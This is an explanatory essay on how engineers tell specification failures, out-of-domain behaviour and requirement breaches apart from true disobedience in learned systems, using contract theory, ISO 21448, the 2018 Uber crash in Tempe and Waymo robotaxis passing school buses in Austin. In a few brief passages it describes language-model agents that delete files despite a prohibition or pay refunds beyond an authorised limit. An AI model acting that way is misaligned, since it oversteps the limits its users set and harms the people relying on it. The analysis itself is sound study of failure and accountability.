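# Specification failure and insubordination in deployed learned systems

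## Specifications, operating domains and what would count as disobedience

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from rules that someone wrote line by line. Much of the software that drives a robotaxi is learned, as are the language models that book, buy, file and delete things for their users. When such a system does harm, engineers distinguish between several causes that others might simply call disobedience. The system may have met conditions that nobody designed it for. Its specification, which states in advance what it must do and under which conditions, may have left the situation out or got it wrong. Or the system may have failed a requirement that clearly applied. All of these are specification failures. Insubordination is narrower, and means that the system knew of an instruction and acted against it.

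Distinguishing these cases matters because they need different evidence and different repairs. To show that a car had left the conditions its makers planned for, an investigator needs a weather record and the document that states those conditions. Showing that the car disobeyed requires knowing what the system had registered and what else it could have done. A better ice sensor may help a car on ice where a stricter instruction would not, but it would do nothing about a software agent that reads a prohibition and deletes the files anyway. The classification also affects who is blamed, so companies have an interest in how a failure is classified.

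### A specification as a contract

Software engineers have long written specifications in the form of contracts. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) explains the idea with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. If the client brings a 9 kg crate, the courier doesn't have to deliver it. Meyer writes that a software routine whose precondition fails likewise "is not bound to do anything". He attributes a broken precondition to a bug in the calling program, and a failure to deliver what the routine promised to a bug in the routine itself.

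A contract is generally written as a pair, C = (A, G), where A is the assumption about the component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees when A holds. According to *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a valid implementation satisfies A ⇒ G, "if A then G". In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so a component breaks the contract only when A holds and G does not. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) gives the same rule for states, which satisfy the contract if the assumption excludes them or the guarantee holds in them.

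| Assumption A | Guarantee G | The contract | What to call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | kept | normal operation |
| holds | fails | broken | requirement breach |
| fails | fails | not broken | out-of-domain behaviour |
| fails | holds | not broken | out-of-domain behaviour that happened to end well |

The scheme also applies to language-model agents, which are models that act through software tools on a user's behalf. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use the example of an agent that pays refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. Suppose the true limit is $100 and the agent pays $900. The assumption failed if the service wrongly reported a limit of $1,000, but the agent broke its guarantee if the service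 correctly reported $100. Their monitor returns a different verdict in each case. A customer's refund request is a trigger inside the guarantee, not an assumption or a promise, and it creates an obligation once it arrives. A user's instruction to an agent works in the same way.

The monitor checks tool calls and other events it can observe at the agent's interface. It can establish that the agent overpaid, but not whether the agent had understood the limit, so a verdict of "guarantee violated" does not establish disobedience.

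Westman and Nyberg (2017), in *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems*, describe a contract as making the component responsible for the guarantee and its environment responsible for the assumptions. In their running example, the parties are a supplier and the client who outsourced the part, so someone is accountable for each side. Whoever writes the assumptions therefore has a good deal of power. Meyer noted that a stronger precondition increases the client's burden and makes the supplier's job easier. A carmaker that assumes dry roads, daylight and orderly traffic will seldom break its contract, which is a legitimate reason to suspect that "outside the specification" can serve as an excuse.

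*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends contracts for learned components, with assumptions about such things as sensor quality, delay and data drift, but treats these contracts as documentation, not formal guarantees. The properties they specify are often statistical. If a contract requires a pedestrian detector to find 999 pedestrians in 1,000, one miss does not violate it. Somebody has to write a separate requirement for the whole vehicle that covers what happens when the detector misses a pedestrian.

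### The same order on dry road and on ice

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) receives an order to brake. Under constant deceleration *a*, a car at speed *v* takes *v/a* seconds to stop and averages *v*/2 while braking, so it travels *v*²/2*a*, ignoring reaction time.

- On dry road the tyres can deliver about 7 m/s². The distance is 225/14, or about 16 m, and the stop takes two seconds.
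- On ice they can deliver perhaps 1 m/s². The distance is 225/2, or about 112 m, and the stop takes fifteen seconds.

The car follows the order both times, braking as hard as the surface allows. If a person is standing 40 m ahead, the car on dry road stops with 24 m to spare, but the car on ice reaches the person at about 12 m/s, having lost only a fifth of its speed.

The contract assumes that the road surface permits a deceleration of 7 m/s² and guarantees that the car will stop within 20 m from a speed of 15 m/s. On ice the assumption is false, so the car does not break the contract even if it hits the person. If the car took 60 m to stop on a dry road because its software applied the brakes late, it would breach the requirement, but that would still not be insubordination.

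Part of the confusion comes from mixing up an instruction with the outcome people wanted from it. Westman and Nyberg cite a principle of requirements engineering that a requirement on a system should be a statement about its environment. "Do not hit anyone" is a statement about the street, while "apply the brakes" is only about the car. If a car is told to apply the brakes, does so, and still slides on ice into a pedestrian, it has followed its instruction, and anyone who calls it disobedient is judging it by an instruction it did not receive.

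### What the car owes when the assumption fails

It would be strange to stop there and declare the car blameless. The stopping distance on water or ice is one of the reasons Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives for putting limits on automated driving at all. Hawkins's guidance for carmakers, written for a safety programme at the University of York, then asks for evidence on three points. The vehicle must operate safely within the defined conditions. It must detect when those conditions no longer hold. And it must then reach a safe state, by handing over to a human driver or by other means. As a formula, the wider specification is

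(A ⇒ G) and (not A ⇒ detect and fall back).

A car that slides 112 m because it failed to detect the ice has kept the narrow contract but broken the wide one. On the same ice, a car doing 5.7 m/s stops in 16 m, so a car that detects the ice early enough can keep its usual stopping distance by slowing down before the order to brake arrives.

This departs from Meyer's advice. Meyer opposed "defensive programming", in which every routine rechecks what its caller should already have ensured, and wanted only one party to be responsible for each condition. That is sensible when the caller is another program, which someone can correct, but not when the condition depends on the weather. The brake controller may go on assuming a dry road, but then another part of the vehicle, called a run-time monitor, has to check that assumption while the car is moving. Similarly, when the refund monitor is run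 live, it blocks an agent's action on a permanent failure of either the assumption or the guarantee.

A system's fallback is what it does when it cannot or should not continue its normal task. For driving, the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), defines fallback in its standard 21448 as the driver or the system either carrying on driving or bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, after a failure or on detecting a limitation or hazardous behaviour. A minimal risk condition is a vehicle state, often a stop, meant to reduce risk when the trip cannot be completed. One of ISO's examples of what can make it necessary is a sensor blocked by ice. At Level 3 automation, a person must be ready to take over, while at Level 4 the system must perform the fallback itself. Fraunhofer's *Narrow frame provides safety* gives the simple example of a vehicle that has left the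 conditions for one of its automated functions, so it moves to a nearby roadside parking area and waits for instructions.

The word "minimal" overstates the definition, which only requires the state to reduce the risk. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. Regulators seem to have noticed the problem with "minimal", since a draft amendment in the *ADS* listing on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". China's mandatory standard of July 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, keeps "minimum risk condition".

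The wider specification also assumes that the monitor can sense ice and that there is somewhere to pull over. Designers can write fallbacks for when those assumptions fail, but at some point they stop and accept the remaining risk.

### Three boundaries that are easy to confuse

"Outside what it was made for" can mean at least three things.

A system's declared operating domain is the set of conditions its makers say they designed it for. For driving systems, this is called the "operational design domain", or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists the usual conditions: geography, time of day, weather, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. ISO notes that "designed" in this definition means "specified". Because the domain is written down, someone can check whether the conditions on a given afternoon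 fell within it.

A specification gap is a situation inside the declared domain for which the specification has either no requirement or a wrong one.

The training distribution is the range of situations represented in the data or environments the system learned from. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) stresses that a distribution of sensor data is conceptually different from a domain that people describe in words. The term "light rain" in a domain document, for example, is represented in the training set only by the images somebody happened to collect, from particular cameras and with the drops falling in particular places.

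Road signs show how the boundaries come apart. For a car developed for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain; the example comes from Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Their review also considers a rare sign that appears in only a few training images, and a sign that the model fails to learn because its developers tuned training for the highest overall score. ISO supplies the case in between, an uncommon sign that the specification omits. Suppose that the specification does cover the two signs the model failed to learn. Then the sorting goes like this:

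| The sign | In the declared domain? | Covered by the specification? | Represented in training? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sign, European car | no | no | probably not | out-of-domain behaviour |
| Uncommon sign left out of the specification | yes | no | perhaps | specification gap |
| Rare sign with few training images | yes | yes | barely | requirement breach |
| Sign missed because of training settings | yes | yes | yes | requirement breach |

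In all four rows, the car may drive on as if the sign were not there, so an investigator has to read the domain document, the specification and the training records to tell the cases apart.

Training data can also cover conditions that the declared operating domain excludes. A fleet may have recorded thousands of hours in snow while its operator declares snow out of bounds. Driving in snow would then be out-of-domain even if the cars handled it well. Hodge and colleagues point out that the domain of a Level 5 vehicle, which by definition can drive anywhere, is the whole world. Its maker could never argue that the car had left its domain, even though the training data would not cover every condition.

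In practice, this means a single monitor is not enough. A geographical fence or a rain sensor can catch a car leaving its declared domain, but not an ordinary-looking street within that domain that is unlike anything in the training data. If the domain includes night, for example, a night scene would be in-domain but unfamiliar to a vision model trained on daytime images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore calls for the surrounding system to ensure that inputs are both in-domain and in-distribution before they reach the learned component.

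GlobalAutoRegs' entry for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal, reached as a compromise among the parties, to describe leaving a domain as a "failure to meet the ODD conditions" instead of a "violation". The new wording is better because snowfall can take a fair-weather car outside its domain without any violation.

### Harm without a malfunction

For most of the history of car electronics, safety engineers worried mainly about faults, such as a broken wire, a corrupted memory cell or a bug in the code. ISO 26262, the older road-vehicle standard, covers what happens when such faults make equipment deviate from its intended function, on the assumption that the function itself is safe. ISO 21448 exists because that assumption is often wrong for systems that must perceive their surroundings. Such a system can behave dangerously without having any fault in the ISO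 26262 sense, and ISO notes that this is particularly relevant where machine learning is involved.

In the newer standard, harm results from a chain of causes that starts with a functional insufficiency. This is either an insufficiency of specification (the omitted road sign) or a performance insufficiency (a limit of technical capability, such as short perception range). The insufficiency may have no effect for years, until a triggering condition, meaning a specific feature of a situation, activates it and produces hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if someone is exposed to the hazard and nobody regains control in time. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard, although every part works as designed. The trigger is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the brake system's inaccurate perception.

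ISO's categories do not exactly match the table of contracts. An insufficiency of specification is roughly a specification gap. A performance insufficiency is a requirement breach if the specification demanded better performance, but ISO uses the term either way. ISO also counts it as misuse when a driver switches the system on outside its declared domain, even if the car could not have prevented it. The standard covers foreseeable misuse of this kind but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. None of its 34 defined terms means disobedience. "Intended behaviour" means what the developer intended, and the standard describes the chain from trigger to harm without referring to what the system knew.

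A broad guarantee leaves smaller gaps in the specification. According to Global Issues, the UN rules of 2026 require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. A competent driver slows down on ice and tries to respond sensibly to an unfamiliar sign. This makes it harder for a maker to argue that the specification didn't cover such situations, though the parties will then argue about what a competent driver would have done. In 2018, a test vehicle whose design had not considered people crossing away from a crosswalk killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Whether a case like that counts as disobedience or a specification failure depends on how broad the guarantee is.

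### What insubordination requires

Disobeying an order is insubordination only if the order was in force and the person received it, understood it and could have carried it out. The same conditions make sense for machines, and roboticists have worked them out in some detail, mostly because they wanted robots that could refuse orders properly.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, start from a distinction in the study of conversation between understanding a request and accepting it. A robot may grasp perfectly well what "Could you deliver the package?" is asking for and still not take the job on. Before it accepts, they argue, five kinds of condition have to hold:

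- **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do it?
- **Capacity.** Is it physically able to, now or normally?
- **Goal priority and timing.** Can it do so right now?
- **Social role.** Does this person's position oblige the robot to comply? In their system a supervisor can give ordinary orders, and some goals are reserved for an administrator.
- **Permissibility.** Would the action violate a norm?

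They wrote part of this into the robot's reasoning as a rule. The robot adopts the goal of doing something if it has an obligation to do it and no permission not to. In their system, a risk of harm gives the robot permission not to do what it is otherwise obligated to do.

The demonstration used a small humanoid robot near the edge of a surface. It sat and stood on command, but declined to walk forward because its sonar found no support ahead. When the order was repeated, it objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person promised to catch it, the robot accepted the promise as an exception to its safety rule, and on the next command it walked. Briggs and Scheutz describe the order as one the robot was "perfectly capable of carrying out", but its refusal was not rebellion. The designers had given the robot grounds for refusing, it stated them, and it complied once they no longer applied.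 A machine that never refused a command would never be insubordinate, but it would be quite dangerous. In later work, *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues call it critical that robots be able to reject commands that would break norms and harm people.

A system that lacks the knowledge or capacity to follow an order cannot comply. Whether the car on ice could comply depends on the instruction, since it could apply its brakes but could not stop in 20 m. Timing is harder to classify, because a system with two conflicting orders can follow either but not both. A lack of authority behind the order, or a norm against the action, can justify a refusal. Failing to comply is insubordination only if the system could have followed the order, the person who gave it was entitled to do so, and nothing excused the system from it.

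Showing that a system could have complied and did not is still not enough to show that it refused. The rule may never have reached it, or it may have learned the wrong aim and pursued it skilfully, like the game-playing agent that ran past the coin its designers wanted it to collect. We also need evidence of what the system knew. Briggs and Scheutz had evidence of a kind that few investigators of learned systems have, because their robot stored its beliefs as explicit statements. Anyone could find the entry recording that there was no support ahead and the rule that turned this entry into a refusal.

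A neural network has no such list to look up. Investigators have to rely on other evidence, such as a written chain of reasoning that includes the rule just before the system breaks it, behaviour that changes when experimenters remove the rule, steps taken to hide the act, or measurements of the network's internal activity. Each of these can be misleading. A model can also repeat a rule on request afterwards without having used it at the time. This difficulty is the strongest reason to think that the line between failure and disobedience blurs in language-model agents. It makes the last condition hard to establish, but the other conditions are as easy to check as before, and in many incidents one of them will already have settled the question.

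### Five questions for placing an incident

1. **Was it inside the domain?** Compare the actual conditions with the declared ones. If they do not match, the narrow contract is intact, and the inquiry moves to whether the system had a duty to notice and fall back, and who put it there.
2. **Did a requirement or instruction cover it?** If the situation was inside the domain and nothing covered it, or what covered it was wrong, this is a specification gap, and the people to ask are those who wrote the specification.
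3. **Did that requirement or instruction reach the system in usable form?** A rule in a manual that no engineer turned into code or training never arrived. Nor did an order garbled by a microphone, or one that had dropped out of the text a language model was working from.
4. **Could the system comply?** Ask this of the exact instruction, at the moment it applied, with the sensors, tools, time and grip then available. Ask also whether an earlier choice, such as the speed on the approach, had taken the option away.
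5. **Is there evidence that it represented the rule and acted against it?** Without such evidence, a system that could have complied and did not has committed a requirement breach. With it, and if nothing entitled the system to refuse, the word is insubordination.

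## A pedestrian the design had not considered: the Tempe crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test vehicle belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system, which had been driving for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the system, was in the driver's seat. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's logs and camera recordings, and their report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash in detail.

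### Inside the declared domain

Uber had set limits on where and when the system could drive in the Tempe area. Conditions that night met all of them:

| Condition | What Uber permitted | The night of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Route | designated routes, mapped in advance | second lap of a mapped 11.2-mile loop |
| Speed | up to 45 mph (72 km/h) | at most 44.8 mph in the last ten seconds |
| Road type | urban and rural roads, no highways | city street |
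| Weather | anything except heavy rain and snow | no rain or snow |
| Surface | dry or wet, no accumulated snow | dry |
| Light | no restriction | night, with street lighting |

The software itself enforced the first limit, since nobody could switch it on away from a mapped route. Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

The design of Uber's driving system "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This was a specification gap, because people crossing away from a crosswalk were within the system's domain. None of the domain's limits excluded them, and Uber knew that its cars would meet them. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to rehearse the situation.

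Arizona law required Herzberg to yield to traffic where she crossed, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any roadway. Someone who judges the car by that broader duty could call the crash a requirement breach. The crash still would not be insubordination, because nobody had turned the duty into a form the software could use for a person in the middle of a block.

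### From detection to impact

The software predicted an object's path using its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already located it) and a goal typical of its class. For example, the software generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects that the software could not identify went into a class called "other". They had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

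The software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it might still predict from a person's measured velocity that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored its tracking history and treated it as new.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the car did |
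|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path | continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | continued |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | continued |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternated between vehicle and other | alternated between the next lane and stationary | continued |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | continued |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | continued |
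| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path | could no longer steer around it; suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path | sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | operator took the wheel |

Herzberg was crossing from left to right throughout, but the software represented her as a succession of new objects that were either stationary or moving up the next lane. Even when a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software still assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of travelling along the lane. The car slowed slightly before the emergency, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn, and it hit her at 39 mph.

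### One second without braking

The software defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a low limit makes the brakes come on gently. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the second began.

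If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software checked whether braking within the same limits could now prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed; otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

Together, these rules meant that the software would brake hard in an emergency only if the situation eased over the next second, for example because the person moved out of the way. An emergency began only when avoiding the collision required more braking than the software was allowed to apply. A second later, the car would be closer and would normally need to brake even harder.

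Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for something that wasn't there. The worry was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not attribute these to false braking. The NTSB accepted that a momentary pause might make technical sense in an experimental system. It objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake hard when a crash had become unavoidable.

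Rough arithmetic suggests that removing the pause alone would have helped little. The car was travelling at about 19.3 m/s when the emergency began, and it covered about 22 m before impact. If deceleration builds up at a constant jerk *j*, the speed lost after *t* seconds is *jt*²/2. At 5 m/s³, 1.2 seconds of braking removes only 3.6 m/s, so the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, and the same cap of 7 m/s², the speed at impact would have been about 23 mph. Tempe police found that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road, so both limits were design choices rather than limits of the brakes or tyres.

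### The brakes that Volvo had fitted

The XC90 came from the factory with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person was driving, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its own system was in control. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

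Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear of it.

Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also tested a standard XC90 on a closed course, using a dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so late recognition was only part of the problem. Much of the difference came from what each system was designed to do after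 recognising an emergency.

### What followed the design and what did not

The car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect that contributed to the crash. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of harm, which occurs without a malfunction.

Most of the sequence followed the design. The software was meant to ignore an object's history when its classification changed, treat unidentified objects as stationary, and assign no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. In an emergency, it was meant to wait one second and then not brake hard if doing so couldn't prevent the crash. Uber had also deliberately switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Some of the perception may have been learned from data, but people made these decisions about how to use its output.

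The misclassification was different, since nobody designed the software to mistake a woman pushing a bicycle for a vehicle. If Uber's specification required the software to recognise pedestrians in such conditions, the misclassification breached that requirement, unless the requirement was only statistical. The two problems made each other worse. The software might have predicted Herzberg's path, even without a crossing goal, if it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian, and the changing classifications would have mattered less if it had kept her tracking history.

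The software was following its instructions when it held off braking during the one second in which it detected an imminent collision. It ignored no instruction to brake for Herzberg, so its behaviour does not resemble disobedience.

### The operator as fallback

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle jaywalkers. Operators had to watch the road, keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and take over in an emergency. The driving software had a specification gap, but the larger system of car and operator had a rule that covered Herzberg, and the operator did not follow it. Much of the disagreement about blame arises because some people are thinking of the software and others of the larger system.

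The fallback depended on the operator noticing the hazard without help from the software, whose first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

But people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and they get worse at it as the automation improves. When a system seldom fails, its supervisor gradually stops checking it, an effect the NTSB calls "automation complacency." Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, the car signaled her to take over once in 39 minutes on public roads.

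Uber had also weakened the fallback. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave operators a tablet for this and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that training staff were uneasy about the change, and that operators found it harder to resist their phones when alone. Uber denied that cost was a factor.

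Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Five days before the crash, according to Wired, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put a second operator back in every car.

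### Who took the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her personal phone. It found that Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, ineffectively overseeing its operators, and lacking adequate measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

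The NTSB does not assign fault or liability when it names a "probable cause", and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Its ranking of the causes still drew criticism. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB correctly described how repeated uneventful trips reduce vigilance, and then inexplicably named the supervisor as the cause.

Green has a point about the ranking. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. But Volvo's brakes would probably have done the same, and so would Uber's later software, according to the company's own simulation. When several changes would each have prevented the crash, that alone does not make the absence of any one of them the main cause.

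The criminal cases ended differently for the company and the operator. Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of March 4, 2019, Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further explanation. Polk returned the case to Maricopa County for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

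In August 2020, a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on July 28, 2023, and Newsday (2023) reported a sentence of three years' supervised probation. According to ABC15, a local television station, the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Nobody else faced criminal charges over the death.

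### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb blame, but that this protects the technology at the person's expense. She defines a moral crumple zone as a case where people misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over what an automated system did.

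One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early press coverage blamed operators who had shut off emergency cooling pumps, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong. Elish doesn't claim that every accident follows this pattern. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer. The machine's operators could not have known about the fault except from patients' reports of pain, and the investigation had identified the cause by the time the accidents became public.

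Elish also discusses Tempe, writing before the NTSB's final report. She notes that within days of the crash the police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but left open the possibility of charges against the operator. She questions whether the job of safety driver was appropriate at all, given what researchers already knew about sudden handovers from machine to human.

The evidence about the phone is the main difficulty for applying her argument here. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. Records from the streaming service Hulu showed her account playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. The inward-facing camera could not see the phone during the drive, but it recorded where she looked:

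- She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed the phone.
- On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.
- In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.
- Her final downward glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five.

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Vasquez had a clear view of the road, working brakes and a job that consisted largely of watching for such hazards. Complacency may explain why her attention drifted over months of uneventful driving, but it explains less well why a show was already playing when the trip began. Based on the NTSB's findings, if anyone in this case meets the conditions for insubordination, it is Vasquez. The ban on phones was in force, her training had covered it, and she could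 have followed it.

A narrower version of Elish's argument still holds. Vasquez can be responsible for her own conduct without being responsible for the suppressed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the missing second operator. She controlled none of those decisions, yet she was the only person prosecutors charged. According to Wired, Tempe police calculated that she could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been watching the road, and they called the crash "entirely avoidable". Visual Expert, the website that carries Green's analysis, objects that the police ignored the well-documented difference between driving a car and supervising one that drives itself.

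Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, so it knew that the ban alone would not keep its operators attentive. Making the safety of other road users depend on that ban was also a design decision.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Testing resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then Uber had changed most of the parts that had failed together in Tempe:

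- **Prediction.** The software could now give a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block. It also kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed.
- **Braking.** Uber removed the one-second pause, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of a crash.
- **Volvo's system.** The warning and automatic brakes stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber changed the frequency of its own radars, and the two companies agreed how the car should choose between conflicting commands.
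- **Supervision.** Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- **Organisation.** Uber created a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager, and began a safety management system that it expected to take four to five years to complete.

The company solved the radar conflict within nine months, which suggests that it was an engineering problem the company could have tackled before putting the cars on public roads.

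Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software. The software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the crash. The repair worked for the case that prompted it, but Uber's engineers knew the details of that case when they made the changes. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, although a car has more time to check what it has detected at 25 mph than at 45.

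## A robotaxi that asked a human and was told wrongly: school buses in Austin, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin. In Texas, a driver must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out and its lights flashing, and may not go on until the bus moves again, as NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* explains. These were requirement breaches, unlike Uber's failure, where the design had left out people who cross away from a crosswalk. In the best-documented case, the Waymo car stopped correctly, asked a person for help, and drove on after the person gave the wrong answer.

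### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing, a stop arm out on its left side and a crossing arm out in front. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and past the stop arm. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident. With this document, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle defects, opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

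The Atlanta video prompted the Austin Independent School District to look through its own recordings, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of its bus drivers had reported a problem, but the onboard cameras had recorded Waymo cars passing the buses. On November 20, the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that listed 19 violations since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

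The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo kept driving, and the district's police chief told WSMV that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

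On December 10, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. No car went back to a workshop, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already updated the software between November 5 and 17. The recall only put the defect and its repair on the federal record.

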